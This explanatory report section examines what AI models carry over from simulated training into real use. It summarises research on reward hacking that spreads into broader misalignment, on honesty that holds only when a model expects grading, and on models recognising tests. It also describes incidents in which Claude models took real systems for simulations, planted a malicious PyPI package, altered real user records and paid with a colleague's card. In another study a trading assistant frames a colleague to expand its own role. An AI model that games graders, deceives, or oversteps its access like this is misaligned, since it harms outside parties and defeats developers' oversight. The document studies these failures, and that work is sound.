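A trick that works on simulated users also works on people when they share the weakness it exploits. El and Zou's trained sales pitches won over human readers about as often as simulated readers, but Zeng and colleagues' agent did worse when a different model played the customer. Some developers train for persuasion directly. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a set of training environments with simulated users in which persuasion is one of the tasks.

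Exploits can also undo the benefit of scoring stated confidence. The agent that learned the shortcut succeeds 80 percent of the time in the simulator and 10 percent of the time in reality. If training also rewards a good Brier score, the agent will learn to say it is 80 percent sure, which is perfectly calibrated in the simulator. In real use, its average Brier score would be 0.58 (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64), far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 percent. It would claim 80 percent confidence while being wrong nine times out of ten, and no test inside the simulator would reveal the problem.

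## What carries over from simulation to real use

Suppose training in a simulated shop works as intended, and the assistant stops promising simulated shoppers an 8K television that isn't for sale. It may have learned a general habit of checking claims before making them. It may have learned only a skill specific to the shop, such as reading the feature table before answering. Or it may have learned a rule that applies only when it believes someone is training or testing it. All three earn the same reward in the simulator, so a developer can't tell them apart by reward alone.

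### Telling a habit from a skill or a rule

A developer could give the assistant an unfamiliar task, such as answering questions about a medicine from its leaflet. They could also change whether the assistant expects anyone to grade its answer. The three possibilities predict different results:

| What the model learned | New task, expects a grade | Shop, expects no grade |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of checking claims | Honest | Honest |
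| Skill at reading feature tables | No better than before | Honest |
| Rule for graded situations | Honest | No better than before |

Most evidence of transfer comes from benchmarks, which models may recognize as tests, so it may not show how they behave in real use. The hindsight-trained shopping assistant did somewhat better on general benchmarks, and models trained on poker did better at math.

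The last column is harder to fill in, because a model may not believe a prompt that promises nobody is grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed the belief through training instead. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbook passages. According to one copy's documents, automated graders reward one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then calculated

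grader gap = (use of style A when graders reward A) − (use of style A when leadership prefers A)

If the first copy uses style A in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that sides with its developers has a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties has a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat. When a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and also saw stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, it answered 4.

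The model's honesty also came to depend on what it believed graders rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. This belief had little effect on whether the early checkpoint kept its promise, but a much larger effect on the late checkpoint. A test about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same change. This was a single run without safety training, so released models may behave differently. But it shows that training on outcomes can produce honesty that lasts only as long as the model expects it to be rewarded.

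Deferring to users' false beliefs looks more like a habit, since it hardly changed when Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader would see the answer. However, the models may not have believed this, a weakness that Højmark and colleagues' method avoids.

### How learned cheating spreads

What a model learns in simulation can also carry over too widely. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models how to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through documents added to earlier training. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on tasks where the cheats worked. For example, a program could pass by shutting itself down before any test ran.

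The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt described cheating as acceptable in that setting. The models still cheated, but they mostly didn't misbehave in other situations.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one of their tests, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if a human colleague is found to have broken the rules, and it can frame the colleague by inventing a violation. Across eight runs in which models learned to cheat,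 they framed the colleague in 4 to 65 percent of trials, while average misconduct across all the tests was only 4.0 to 12.8 percent. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained the same way, had framing rates of 65 and 39 percent. The largest model showed hardly any increase when it learned about the cheats from its prompt.

Using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced in Llama-3.3-70B both the spread of misalignment from cheating and its remedy, inoculation prompting. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a mix of ten measures, unless the training prompt included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". With that statement, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, by contrast,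 had found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance, through about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak approvingly of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents (0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). A model's statements about its values are therefore a poor guide to how training will affect its other behavior.

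These experiments rewarded models for cheating on code, not for misleading a customer, so they don't show that a simulated shop that rewards bluffing would have the same effect. They do show that what carries over depends on more than the reward. Inoculated and ordinary models earned reward for the same cheats, but they behaved differently later because their prompts described those cheats differently.

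A remedy that appears to work may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and its score on TruthfulQA didn't fall. But when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

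The same happened when the training data was 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful replies. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent on standard questions but reached 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code. After training with inoculation prompts, innocent prompts with a similar form could also bring the misconduct back. Training on the model's own outputs or including its reasoning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

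These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may produce weaker triggers. If good conduct can be tied to its training context in the same way, an assistant trained to describe televisions accurately might do so only in conversations that resemble the simulated shop. A test of transfer therefore has to vary the format and subject of the conversation, as well as whether the model expects to be graded.

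### Recognizing a test

A model can apply a rule specific to tests only if it can recognize a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether the internal activity of six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, differs between evaluation and real use. They recorded each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences to get a direction in that activity, then used it to score new prompts. At each model's best layer, the scores separated questions from an honesty benchmark from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

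At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to the honesty questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal score barely predicted which replies contained one. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model mistakes a test for real use just because its replies show no suspicion.

Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in subject and style, so the scores may partly reflect those differences. The study measured recognition but did not test whether it improved the models' behavior. In OLMo-3, the distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, so models don't need training in simulators to acquire it.

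Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and this has already affected how outsiders judge them. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was in a test.

### When the simulation was real

The opposite mistake is to treat real use as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open.

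In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It spent hours trying to obtain an email address and a phone number, then published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

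Anthropic tested whether the evidence was too hard to interpret by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed moments from the incident with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent. It still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

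A model didn't have to believe it was in a simulation to cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's website, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and downloaded and altered user records. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replayed runs in which it touched the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it access.

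All of this happened during evaluations, and it doesn't show that training in simulators caused the behavior. Anthropic found no single cause, but it suggests that models may lean toward assuming they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was fake. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a "sandbox anyway". Such excuses became less common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged them overall.

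Later tests cast more doubt on the idea that simulated consequences teach models to care about real ones. Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise and looked for severe harm, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 caused such harm in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, and nobody was hurt, but if a model's restraint depends on that judgment, it could cause the same harm in real use when it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

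Training in simulators gives a model little reason to doubt that it is in one, because during training it always is. Even a reward for calibration would favor complete certainty that the setting is simulated. A simulated shop can therefore teach an assistant how often a television has 8K when its listing doesn't say, but not how often customers are real.

Developers can instead train a model to behave the same way whether or not the setting is real. Anthropic has done this by altering existing tasks so that a legitimate barrier makes them impossible, and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the barrier. To test the effect, it continued training from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, adding a wider range of such environments. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The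 average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the added environments.

This result is some of the best evidence that simulated training can teach a fairly general habit of taking inconvenient evidence seriously. However, one language model ran the scenarios and another graded them, so the result could still partly reflect a rule the model learned for tests. Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's training because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

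### Telling the model who is judging

If models learn rules about their graders anyway, developers could try to use them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator. In real use, they give the model a label describing a stricter evaluator than any used in training.

They tested this on sycophancy with a very narrow task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

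| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that isn't given s has no incentive to correct anyone. If the model is given s, it earns the most by being truthful when s is below 1 and always agreeing when s is above 1.

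Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a label of zero suggestibility, which the models had never seen in training. The rate of wrong agreement was 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without labels and 47.6 percent for models trained with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy was 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for models trained without labels. The labeled models' figures are averages over nine runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the label closely, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

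The step to the stricter evaluator was also small, because truthfulness already earned the highest reward for about half of the labels used in training and the model only had to continue that pattern. In a second experiment, on biased political articles, labels raised even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 percent, but the model had scored 82.0 percent before any training on those articles.

By design, the method also makes the model's honesty depend on who it thinks is judging. The trained model wrongly agreed more often when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned a harmful version of this behavior, giving bad advice only to users whom a note described as gullible. A strict label might not help much if the rest of the conversation suggests someone easier to please.

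### Effects on ordinary conversation

Researchers could test directly whether training agents on consequences reduces everyday sycophancy by measuring sycophancy in ordinary chat before and after the training. The closest result is from *RLHS*, where hindsight training in the simulated shop barely lowered a general sycophancy score.

Studies of open models at different stages of training offer a rougher comparison, because some of these models finish with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Yang and colleagues found that agreement with users' opinions rose substantially at that stage in OLMo 3. In Tülu 3 it rose only from 92.0 to 93.5 percent, but it was already near the maximum. Caving on factual questions, where correctness training might help most, rose from 63.8 to 67.9 percent in OLMo 3 and from 45.1 to 45.7 percent in Tülu 3.

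*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used a different test on OLMo 3 and found that the sycophancy from preference training persisted through the final training stage. Rewarding correct answers did not remove it in either study. That final stage mostly rewards answers rather than actions with lasting effects, so it is only a partial stand-in for training in an environment with consequences.

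Using a model as an agent can make it more sycophantic, however it was trained. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same model's sycophancy varies with the number of turns, the kind of feedback and its chances to reconsider. An agent that pauses mid-task for a user's comments is therefore more exposed to pressure than a chatbot that answers once. A fair comparison would test the agent-trained model and the same model without agent training in identical conversations, including some in which the user's objections are sound.
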